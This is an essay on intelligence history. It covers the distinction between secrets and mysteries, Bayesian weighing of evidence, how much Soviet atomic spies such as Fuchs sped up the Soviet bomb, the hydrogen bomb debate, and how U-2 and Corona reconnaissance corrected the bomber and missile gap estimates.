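# Decisive secrets obtained by spies, defectors and reconnaissance rather than analysis

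## Secrets, estimates and the ways secrets are obtained

Governments at war, or afraid of war, hide facts from one another, such as how many missiles they own, where the missiles are, how a new weapon works and whether anyone has given the order to attack. Intelligence services exist largely to discover these facts. They can reason from what they already know, or get the facts from someone or something close enough to observe them, such as a paid official, a deserter with a good memory or a camera in an aircraft. Many famous episodes in the history of espionage depended on a fact that a service learned by observation. It is harder to say whether good reasoning could have reached the same fact.

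### Secrets and mysteries

A secret is a fact that someone knows and is hiding, while a mystery is a question with no settled answer yet, such as what a leader will decide next year. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council (the body that produces the government's joint estimates), made the distinction familiar, though he prefers the word "puzzle" to "secret". *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2008 report by Treverton and Bryan Gabbard for RAND, an American research organisation, describes a puzzle as a question one could answer for certain with information that exists somewhere, such as how many missiles the other side has and how accurate they are. No amount of information settles a mystery, so analysts can only frame it. *Risks and Riddles*, Treverton's 2007 essay in Smithsonian magazine, explains that they do this by picking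 out the factors that matter and applying some sense of how those factors have interacted before.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar who had chaired the same council, offered a quicker test in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), his evidence to a US commission on the intelligence agencies. Secrets are things one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. Stealing does not help with a mystery, because the other side does not know the answer either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

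Puzzles are hard to solve when there is too little information, and a missing piece is usually still valuable if it is found later. Mysteries, according to Treverton, often come with too much information, most of it noise, and the answer may depend on what one's own side does next.

Treverton and Gabbard add that puzzles typically concern things and mysteries typically concern people. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it misleads in the cases that matter most. An order to attack on Sunday at dawn concerns people, yet once a general signs it, a clerk can copy it like a blueprint. The week before, when the general was still undecided, there was no order to copy. Likewise, what a leader believes now is a secret, while what the leader will believe next spring is a mystery. Specialists do not always agree on how to classify a case. Treverton treats the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001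 as a mystery up to the moment the hijackers boarded. Joseph Caddell of the US National Intelligence University, in *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017), counts the same plot among the "big puzzles", rare secret schemes that somebody has already set in motion. Caddell's usage is more helpful, because the plotters already had a plan and knew what it was, even though its success was still uncertain.

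### Collection, analysis and the channels

Collection means obtaining new evidence, and analysis means drawing conclusions from evidence already in hand. In *AI and Expertise* (2026), an American counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes them as the senses and the sense-making that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so the service recruits somebody who has access to them. Access means being able to observe or copy the secret itself, in person or by instrument.

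Textbooks present collection and analysis as stages in a cycle. Policymakers state a concern, planners turn it into tasks for the collectors, analysts assemble what comes back, and a finished assessment returns to the policymakers. Treverton and Gabbard, in the RAND report, write that if the cycle ever ran that way it no longer does, since raw reports often go straight to the top. Caddell's point that collection and analysis steer each other is more relevant to secrets. Aircraft, sensors and case officers are scarce, and a service points them where its analysts expect trouble. It won't send an aircraft to look for a plot that nobody suspects. Even discoveries that look like pure spying therefore depend partly on reasoning, because someone has to judge that a place is worth looking at, although that judgement doesn't give the service the fact it is looking for.

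Human sources are the oldest means of obtaining secrets. An agent in place passes on secrets while keeping a post inside the target organisation, and so can answer follow-up questions and report later changes of plan. A defector leaves the target side and can tell only what he or she knew up to that day, so the information gradually goes out of date. Most human collection is done by overt collectors, such as military attachés and debriefers, rather than through espionage, according to *What is Intelligence?*, a guide by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

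Other channels rely on instruments. Overhead reconnaissance is photography or sensing from aircraft and satellites. It covers ground that agents cannot reach, but an ordinary camera cannot photograph what is under a roof. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar pulses or the data a missile transmits during a test flight. It requires the target to transmit something and, if the message is in cipher, someone who can break the cipher. Physical samples are pieces of the target or traces of it, such as radioactive dust that an aircraft filters from the air after a bomb test. American agencies group much of this work under "measurement and signature intelligence", the study of a target's physical attributes.

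Open sources are those anyone may read, hear or buy, such as newspapers, broadcasts, journals and commercial databases. Their value depends on the subject. Nye guessed that clandestine sources might have to supply 90 per cent of the answer to a question about North Korea, and perhaps 10 per cent of the answer to one about the environment or AIDS. He compared stolen information to a few very good pieces of a jigsaw, and open sources to the picture on the lid, without which it is hard to see where the pieces go.

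### Why reasoning alone can fail

Suppose an analyst is trying to judge whether a closed shed on a military base holds missiles. From everything known about the country and its army, the analyst puts the probability at 10 per cent. The base has a double fence, guards and deliveries at night. How much should these details change the estimate?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the answer. Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the CIA, explained its use for intelligence work in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1970), in the form that is easiest to handle:

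posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 per cent becomes 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after considering a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's example, troops move up to a border, and the analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so the odds of war double.

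If this army uses the same fence, guards and night deliveries for its tanks, that evidence is just as probable without missiles as with them. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability stays at 10 per cent. An analyst could study the fence for a year without changing that estimate, because the evidence does not distinguish missiles from tanks.

Then somebody takes a photograph through the open door that shows what looks like a missile. It could be a dummy or a misread shadow, but suppose the picture is a thousand times more probable if the missiles are there than if they are not. The posterior odds are then 1/9 × 1,000, or about 111 to 1. The photograph has raised the probability from 10 per cent to just over 99 per cent, which no analysis of the fence could have done.

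Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts, uses "diagnosticity" for the property that the photograph has and the fence lacks. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Analysts commonly find that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation fits its rivals just as well.

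The shed is a deliberately hard case, though, and real evidence is rarely so useless. Weak clues can add up quickly, as Zlotnick's earlier article *A Theorem for Prediction* shows with two boxes of poker chips. One box is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, the other is the reverse, and a gambler draws from one of them without knowing which. A single red chip has a likelihood ratio of only 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. But after twenty draws with twelve reds, the odds for the mostly red box are better than 5 to 1, and after a hundred draws with 56 reds they are well over 100 to 1. By the same arithmetic, ten clues about the shed with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to replace the photograph.

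Inference from scraps can succeed in principle, but the clues have to be independent, and in intelligence they seldom are. Five reports of the same night delivery count as one clue. A clue also counts for less if earlier evidence has already led the analyst to expect it. Zlotnick imagines a large country that has threatened a small one for weeks and then moves its troops to the border. By then the analyst takes only one alternative to invasion seriously, extreme pressure short of invasion, and a government applying such pressure would move its troops too. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1 just as the crisis peaks, and the troop movement barely helps the analyst choose between the two explanations.

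Experiments at the University of Michigan suggest how much better reasoning can improve an estimate. Researchers asked people to judge, item by item, how strongly a series of invented events pointed to war. When those judgements, multiplied together, implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war (95 per cent), the same people's overall estimate was typically about 2 to 1 (67 per cent). Disciplined analysis can close that gap, but it cannot justify more confidence than the evidence supports.

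Heuer had the opposite worry, that intelligence services overrate new information. *Do You Really Need More Information?*, another chapter of his book, describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, first with five items of data per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy did not change, but their confidence rose at every step. Heuer concluded that there are practical limits to what collecting more information can achieve, and that analysis has more room for improvement.

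The experiment is a sound warning about the volume of information, but it did not test the value of decisive evidence such as the photograph. The handicappers chose their five best items first, so each later batch was less useful by their own ranking, and no item revealed the result of the race. Heuer himself separates questions that depend mainly on the analyst's picture of how the world works from questions where the method is agreed and accuracy depends on correct and complete data. He gives the combat readiness of a division as an example of the second kind, and the contents of a shed would be another. His case for analysis over collection is strongest for the first kind, mysteries, and weakest for the second, secrets.

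A source with access to a secret may still be wrong or lying. In place of the photograph, the analyst might have an agent who would report missiles nine times in ten if they were there and one time in ten if they were not, through error, invention or loyalty to the other side. The likelihood ratio would then be 9, and the analyst would end at even odds. A human report can thus be alarming and true but still unconvincing. Zlotnick warned that an analyst who finds missiles implausible will be tempted to rate the agent as unreliable for reporting them, which counts the prior opinion twice. Evidence also weakens with time because governments change their minds, so an assurance given in January, or a decision copied from government files that month, is weaker evidence of policy in February.

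Zlotnick spent years on the mathematics but still conceded the main point to the practical officers around him. They wanted more "evidence which almost speaks for itself" and felt it would help them more than any formal logic. He replied only that analysts must do their best with what they have.

### When a secret counts as decisive

A secret was decisive if a major decision or outcome would probably have been different without it, with everything else unchanged. A secret may have changed the outcome, hastened one that was coming anyway, or only confirmed what the decision-makers already believed.

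The shed can illustrate all of them. Suppose a government will blockade the coast if it thinks missiles are more likely than not. At 10 per cent it does nothing, but the photograph raises the probability to 99 per cent and it sends the ships, so the photograph changed the outcome. If a second aircraft would have brought back the same picture a week later, the photograph hastened the blockade. That would also have changed the outcome if the missiles would have been ready to fire by then. If ministers had been 95 per cent sure from the start, the photograph would have raised their odds from 19 to 1 to 19,000 to 1 without changing their decision, though it might have helped them prove their case to their allies.

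Nobody can rerun history without a given secret, so any grade of its importance is a judgement. The best evidence is what the decision-makers believed and planned before the secret arrived, and what they were about to learn from other sources. The recollections of retired spies, and of the services that ran them, need more caution, since both have reason to overstate the importance of what they obtained.

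Each case also raises the question of whether a capable analyst could have inferred the fact from evidence already held. This is separate from the grade. A spy's report may have changed the course of a war even though the answer was already in unread files, and a fact no one could have deduced may have made no difference. The main danger in judging this is hindsight, because clues look far more telling once the answer is known. Zlotnick's strict rule for replaying old crises was to use only the evidence available before the outcome and to weigh it as the analysts of the day honestly weighed it.

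The claim examined here is that decisive facts are often contingent, and that people learn contingent facts through access. Treverton uses "contingent" for answers that depend on the future, but here it describes a fact that could easily have been different while everything an outsider can observe stayed the same. Examples are the date on an attack order and which of forty identical sheds holds the missiles. The laws of physics are not contingent in this sense, since they are the same for both sides and a good laboratory can rediscover them. If the claim is right, it limits what any reasoner without access can know, including an AI system. It would be wrong if analysts had regularly worked out such facts from scraps of information, and much less useful if sources with access had misled their readers as often as they informed them.

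## Technical knowledge that others could rediscover: the atomic spies

Even if a government hides its drawings of an atomic bomb, any competent group with enough time, money and material can work out how to build one, because uranium behaves the same way in every laboratory. Stealing the secret lets the thief avoid some of the first inventors' wrong turns, but the theft is worth only as much as the time it saves.

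The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known test of whether secrets obtained by spies are decisive. Soviet agents inside the British and American projects sent papers home for years, and the bomb that the Soviet Union exploded on 29 August 1949 copied an American one. But Soviet physicists had started working on the problem before any agent reported on it.

### What Soviet physicists found alone

Nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, was discovered at the end of 1938. Physicists in several countries then asked whether one splitting atom could set off others fast enough to cause an explosion. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote a series of papers on the question between 1939 and 1941. The last, which the war kept out of print, estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain the reaction. The estimate was in kilograms rather than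 tons, which meant a bomb could be small enough to be practical.

They had built on an article that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published openly, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same article for the secret 1940 memorandum that started the British bomb project. So two pairs of physicists at opposite ends of Europe reached much the same conclusion from the same article, without a spy passing information between them.

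Other able physicists failed to work out how much material a bomb needed. Germany had Werner Heisenberg and a head start, yet he was still unclear about the amount when he heard the news of Hiroshima as a prisoner in an English country house that the British had bugged. Historians disagree about whether he had blundered, had never tried very hard or had kept the answer to himself. Whatever the reason, even when others could rediscover a secret, they may not do so during a war.

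### What the agents delivered

In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to check the Frisch–Peierls argument, reported that a uranium bomb was possible and that Britain could have one within a few years. Winston Churchill approved the work based on their report. A copy from John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" ring of Soviet agents in British government service, reached Moscow in October, but nobody there acted on it.

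The German army's advance on the city that autumn was a sufficient reason. Holloway gives a second, that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and its spies, suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge agents was too good. In an official history, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) describe this more mildly, writing that Beria treated the information "with the utmost care".

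Beria's suspicion was reasonable in someone who could judge only the source. An enemy hoping to make the Soviet Union waste scientists on a fantasy would have sent just such a document, so its arrival was little evidence that it was genuine. A physicist could repeat the calculations and run the experiments, after which the honesty of the source would hardly matter. This makes stolen physics much easier to verify than other stolen information, but Beria could not do the checking himself. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, later complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score.

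About a year passed before anyone able to evaluate the MAUD report read it. By then Stalin had also received intelligence about German work on a bomb, and on 28 September 1942 he ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead it, saw the British papers that autumn and sent his evaluation to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 27 November. He judged that very good physicists had written the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit the secret reports with overturning the Soviet assumption that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

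Minds in Moscow therefore changed partly because of the physics and partly because of the news that the British and Americans had decided to build a bomb. Soviet scientists could have worked out for themselves that a bomb was possible, but they could only have guessed at the decision, as Georgy Flerov did when Western journals stopped publishing on fission.

Kurchatov's laboratory had only about 100 people in 1944, including support staff. On 29 September 1944 he wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new material on the uranium problem. He described a concentration of scientific and engineering resources abroad without precedent in the history of science, and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and in separating the useful form of uranium from the rest. Espionage had given him an extraordinary view of the American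 effort, and he used it to plead for resources. Beria took charge of the project in December.

The most valuable reports came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had fled to Britain and joined its bomb project in 1941. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York, then at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, from August 1944 to June 1946. From there he reported on plutonium, an artificial element that can replace uranium in a bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium samples to study, so some of what Fuchs told them about its behaviour was new to them. He also seems to have described the plutonium bomb in some detail.

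He was one of several sources there. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, credit spies such as Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, with giving the Soviet Union a reasonably good understanding of how the Americans had built the atomic bomb. Because several people were reporting from the same laboratory, Moscow could also compare their accounts, which must have mattered to a man as suspicious as Beria.

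Kurchatov could tell almost nobody where the information came from. He shared some of the papers with Khariton, who became the chief designer, and kept the rest to himself. His other colleagues admired his scientific intuition, and he let them believe that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems.

The agents were less successful at learning how the Americans planned to use the bomb. Physicists at Los Alamos could pass on technical information, but politicians in Washington made the decision to use the weapon. Beria learned that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. But Holloway has found no sign that Stalin knew of the plan to drop bombs on Japan. Hiroshima came as a shock, and Stalin brought forward his own attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours because he feared the war would end without him.

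Hiroshima also led Stalin to make the bomb the country's highest priority, which years of excellent intelligence had failed to do. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for about 400 more people. Stalin made his decision on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing had publicly revealed the most useful fact about the bomb, that it worked.

### What no agent could deliver

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium, and it had hardly prospected for any at home. That spring Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, had searched defeated Germany and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a town called Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project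 came from Eastern Europe.

According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 prospected for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, together roughly half the workforce. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium.

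Even with stolen knowledge, the Soviet Union struggled to run its plants. Problems shut down its first plutonium production reactor for a year. Although Fuchs had worked on the enrichment process that the Americans later adopted as their standard, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The 1949 bomb test seemed astonishingly early to Americans, but it came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

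This limits how much time the spies can have saved. However early Fuchs's description of the design arrived, the bomb could not be built until the plutonium was ready. His help shortened the project only where a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of ore or a broken reactor, would have delayed it.

### How much time the spies saved

Published estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from six months to two years, and most of the people who made them had an interest in the answer. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Fuchs had gone to prison that March. It was more comfortable for an American official to blame the loss of the nuclear monopoly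 on a British traitor than to credit Soviet competence.

Five months later, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) raised the lower end of that range. It put the gain at 18 months "as a minimum" from four men together, a list that did not include Hall: Fuchs, Greenglass, the British physicist Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had fled east in 1950. The committee, which Congress had created in 1946, also pointed out that nobody had reported a successful act of atomic espionage against the United States since that year.

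Its staff reached the figure by estimating how much the Americans would have gained from the same information. They reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, the American programme would now be at least 18 months further on. The Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant before they knew which was best, and a country with spies could skip the two less effective ones.

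The argument has two weak points. First, the committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled, although it expected Soviet scientists to have everything he knew after that. Second, the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path at once rather than skipping the alternatives, because Stalin cared more about speed than cost. The committee conceded that Russia might have broken the American monopoly without help.

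After the Cold War, Russian intelligence veterans and physicists argued over who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. When former intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information lay behind the success, the physicists were incensed and published secret records to show what they had done themselves, as the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite recounts in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that spies had made the bomb. The scientists freely admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it left many questions they had to answer themselves. Some of their colleagues discovered that results they had taken for Soviet work came from Los Alamos.

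In a recent Russian estimate, Kovalchuk and colleagues at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory put the saving at "approximately a year". They insist that the intelligence would have been useless without the physicists' own calculations and proof. An institute named after Kurchatov can be expected to credit the physicists, but they also give the spies generous credit, and their estimate falls within the American range. Holloway, who has no stake in the reputation of either the physicists or the spies, says only that the Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though more slowly.

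Dean and the committee belonged to the same small Washington circle and published within months of each other, so their figures are hardly independent and the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. None of these estimates includes a stage-by-stage reconstruction of how the project would have gone without spies.

The second Soviet bomb design offers a rough check on how much time the spies saved. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. Their colleagues were also working on their own design, which was lighter than the copy and considerably more powerful. The Soviet Union tested it in September 1951. If the designers had relied on their own ideas from the start, the first Soviet test might have come then, about two years later than it did.

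The comparison could mislead in either direction. By 1951 the designers had learned a good deal from building and exploding the copy, and they might have needed longer without that experience. But the copy also had priority for people and plutonium, so a team working only on its own design might have finished sooner. Two years is still a sensible upper estimate, and five or ten would be hard to defend.

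### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the design that the physicist Edward Teller then favoured, and in 1948 he passed papers about it to the Soviet Union. That design did not work. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach in 1951, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in an explosion code-named Mike. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on the same principle three years later, soon enough to raise suspicions of spying.

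Americans were arguing about Fuchs's part even before the Mike test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret memorandum of May 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had proved wrong, so anyone who followed Fuchs's information would have failed too. Teller replied that the old and new designs were not so far apart, and that Fuchs had worked on a scheme containing one element of the eventual solution. Wellerstein and Geist explain that if Teller was right, the Soviet Union might be ahead, and J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who had resisted Teller's programme had squandered a lead. Bethe's view implied that Oppenheimer had been wise to hold back.

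Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, sided with Bethe on Fuchs and offered another explanation of how the Soviet Union could have got the key idea. An explosion in the open air scatters debris that other countries can collect, and Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have recognised the idea in the debris from Mike. British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got it from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. If Soviet scientists learned it from Mike, the Americans who pressed for an early test, including Teller, gave away more than Fuchs did. But Bethe said he could not prove that Soviet scientists had done so, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that nobody knew whether they had used the fallout.

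A Soviet physics journal translated their article in 1991 to provoke the country's own weapon designers into publishing. Five years later, after the authorities had relaxed some of the secrecy rules, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) gave the designers' side. German Goncharov, who had worked on the 1955 bomb, published a detailed chronology the same year.

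The dates fit poorly with the fallout theory. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov quotes a memo of January 1954, fourteen months after Mike, in which Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designers, discussed a related scheme but still showed no grasp of the crucial step. News of a huge American explosion on 1 March 1954 then convinced the Soviet team that an effective method existed. They had just given up one approach as hopeless and knew that another could not reach such power, so only one family of designs remained. They found the answer in March and April.

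If this account is right, the Americans revealed that a solution existed, and Soviet scientists found it by elimination. Other evidence supports this. According to Holloway, Soviet leaders had not even been sure that Mike was a hydrogen bomb. Analysis of the debris that Soviet aircraft collected from the 1954 tests confirmed the type of explosion but did not reveal the design. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had hit on the same principle, though they thought it probable from the power of the American tests. They would have had no reason to write this in a secret letter to their own leaders if they had copied the idea.

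In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) recalls a 1996 conference at which Vladimir Barkovsky, a veteran of Soviet intelligence, described collecting Fuchs's papers from him in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky showed sketches from a patent that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed at Los Alamos in May 1946 for the scheme that Teller had cited against Bethe. The Soviet Union therefore had part of the solution in its files six years before its designers used it. Goncharov explains that the designers preferred a simpler arrangement and kept Fuchs's as a backup without analysing it. In 1948 neither they nor the Americans knew which part of the papers mattered.

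The Soviet government also unintentionally ran something close to a controlled experiment. After the papers arrived, it formed two groups of theorists and showed the intelligence to only one. That group, under Zeldovich, spent years on the design Teller had favoured and helped to prove at the end of 1953 that it would not work. Sakharov, in the other group, devised a different bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. It had about twenty times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, and Wellerstein and Geist think that the work on it paved the way for the success of 1955. The separation between the groups was not complete, because Beria had the papers shown to the head of Sakharov's group in 1950, but Sakharov had already had his idea by then.

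Some writers still suspect another spy. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported a claim by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman that someone at Los Alamos had given the secret away, but historians called their case sketchy. Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the Soviet documents to support this. They add that the Russian security services would surely have claimed credit if they could, because doing so would have embarrassed Sakharov, by then a famous dissident.

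Espionage did help start the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, because the first government resolutions on it came after Fuchs delivered information in 1948. But those resolutions ordered only a study. The government ordered the building of a bomb in February 1950, weeks after President Truman publicly announced that the United States would work on one.

### Did one or two years matter?

Braithwaite thinks that a saving of six months to two years was insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. Forecasts of the time support this view. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and a test two years later than the actual one would have taken place in 1951, within that range.

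Other Americans had counted on much longer. In the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Colonel Raymond Franck of the US Air Force Academy writes that the original containment policy assumed about a decade without a usable Soviet bomb, and that the test came at least five years too early for Western comfort. By that reckoning, a test in 1951 would still have come three years too early. Spies account for part of the surprise. The rest came from underestimating Soviet scientists and Stalin's willingness to spend whatever it took.

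However, timing can matter a great deal in a crisis. The 1949 Soviet test set off the debate that preceded Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. In June 1950, ten months after the test, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Without the spies, Stalin might have had to decide whether to approve the invasion before he had an atomic bomb.

The best argument for calling the atomic spies decisive depends on what Stalin would have done without the bomb. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and he blockaded Berlin in 1948 without having one. An American monopoly might have held him back in Korea, but his record suggests otherwise. On the evidence so far, the spies hastened a bomb that the Soviet Union would have built anyway.

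## Numbers and hidden programmes: what overflights and defectors corrected

A physicist in Moscow could check a stolen calculation by repeating it, but no experiment in Washington could show how many bombers the Soviet Union owned, because the number depended on what Soviet leaders had chosen to build. American analysts in the 1950s had to estimate it from what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders seemed to want. They badly overestimated the number of bombers, and then the number of long-range missiles, until overhead photographs of the bases corrected their estimates.

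### The bomber gap

At an air display over Moscow in 1955, Western observers thought they saw at least 20 M-4 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed nearly a match for the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet air force had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand again in different formations, and those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Analysts took 20 in the air to mean up to 40 in service, because they knew that an air force can never fly all its aircraft at once.

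A larger error came from projecting the Soviet bomber force several years ahead. In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the government, on the Soviet ability to attack the United States. They conceded that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, so they also relied on judgements about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that those leaders would feel bound to threaten American nuclear forces, would have to depend on aircraft until missiles were ready, and would therefore put great effort into long-range bombers. Later that year the agencies expected Soviet units to have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

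Each step of the argument was reasonable, but it relied on Soviet leaders wanting heavy bombers more than they ever did. They built fewer than 100 Bisons, kept about 100 of another type, the Bear, and turned to missiles.

In the summer of 1956 the CIA began flying over the Soviet Union with the U-2, a spy plane that cruised above the reach of Soviet fighters. In July it photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. According to the CIA's history of the U-2, the photographs enabled the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. If so, they were decisive for at least one expensive decision, but the CIA is not a neutral judge of its own aircraft.

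The estimates came down slowly because an empty base showed only that no bombers were there that day, and because the CIA guarded the pictures so closely that many of its own analysts could not see them. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957, but according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The forecast for 1959 then fell in one year from 250 to 450 heavy bombers to between 100 and 150, as the president's son and aide John Eisenhower noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

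### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to reach the United States, and weeks later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, as Parkinson and Potter recount in *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a history written for the agency.

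The analysts could follow tests of the missile, which they called the SS-6, but the only launch site they knew of was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. In February 1960 they therefore based their forecast on factory output. They assumed one missile plant for the low end and two for the high end, and predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, when there were actually four.

Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of SS-6 missiles and wait for a smaller successor, because the SS-6 was enormous and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Analysts could see that the missile was clumsy, but they could not see that decision. The best evidence that the Soviet Union meant to deploy the SS-6 widely was that it kept testing it.

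In an August 1960 estimate, reprinted by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, US intelligence agencies wrote that direct evidence was insufficient, so they had argued partly from "more general considerations" such as Soviet strategic ideas and production habits. They had tried to calculate how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They offered three possible programmes. The director of central intelligence chose the one with 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200.

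The agencies then cut their figures twice within four months:

| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force: at least 120; Army and Navy: "a few") | 150–300 (Air Force: 550; Army and Navy: 100–200) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |
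| Actual number, established later | 4 | 91 |

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, account for most of the drop between June and September. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers on a route that would have taken him over two suspected missile sites. Corona returned its first usable film that August. Its pictures were coarser than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and in June and July 1961 they revealed two ICBM complexes. Interpreters could recognise them because they closely resembled the installations at the test ranges, which the U-2 had already photographed.

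The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains an estimate that by September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected places were empty. These findings fitted what Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had said that spring about the weakness of the missile force.

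A rough calculation shows why finding few launch complexes had become informative. The agencies assumed eight launchers per complex, so 200 launchers would have meant 25 complexes. If those were scattered at random and the satellite had covered half the likely ground, it should have photographed about a dozen. The chance of finding five or fewer is about 1 in 500. In June the agencies still could not tell whether they had seen so few missiles because few existed or because they had looked in few places.

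The new evidence also corrected an underestimate. In 1960 the agencies had expected the medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, to level off at about 250 launchers, and had believed the missiles were deployed in mobile units. They now identified fixed sites in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine and raised the forecast to between 350 and 450 launchers, including those for a new, longer-range missile.

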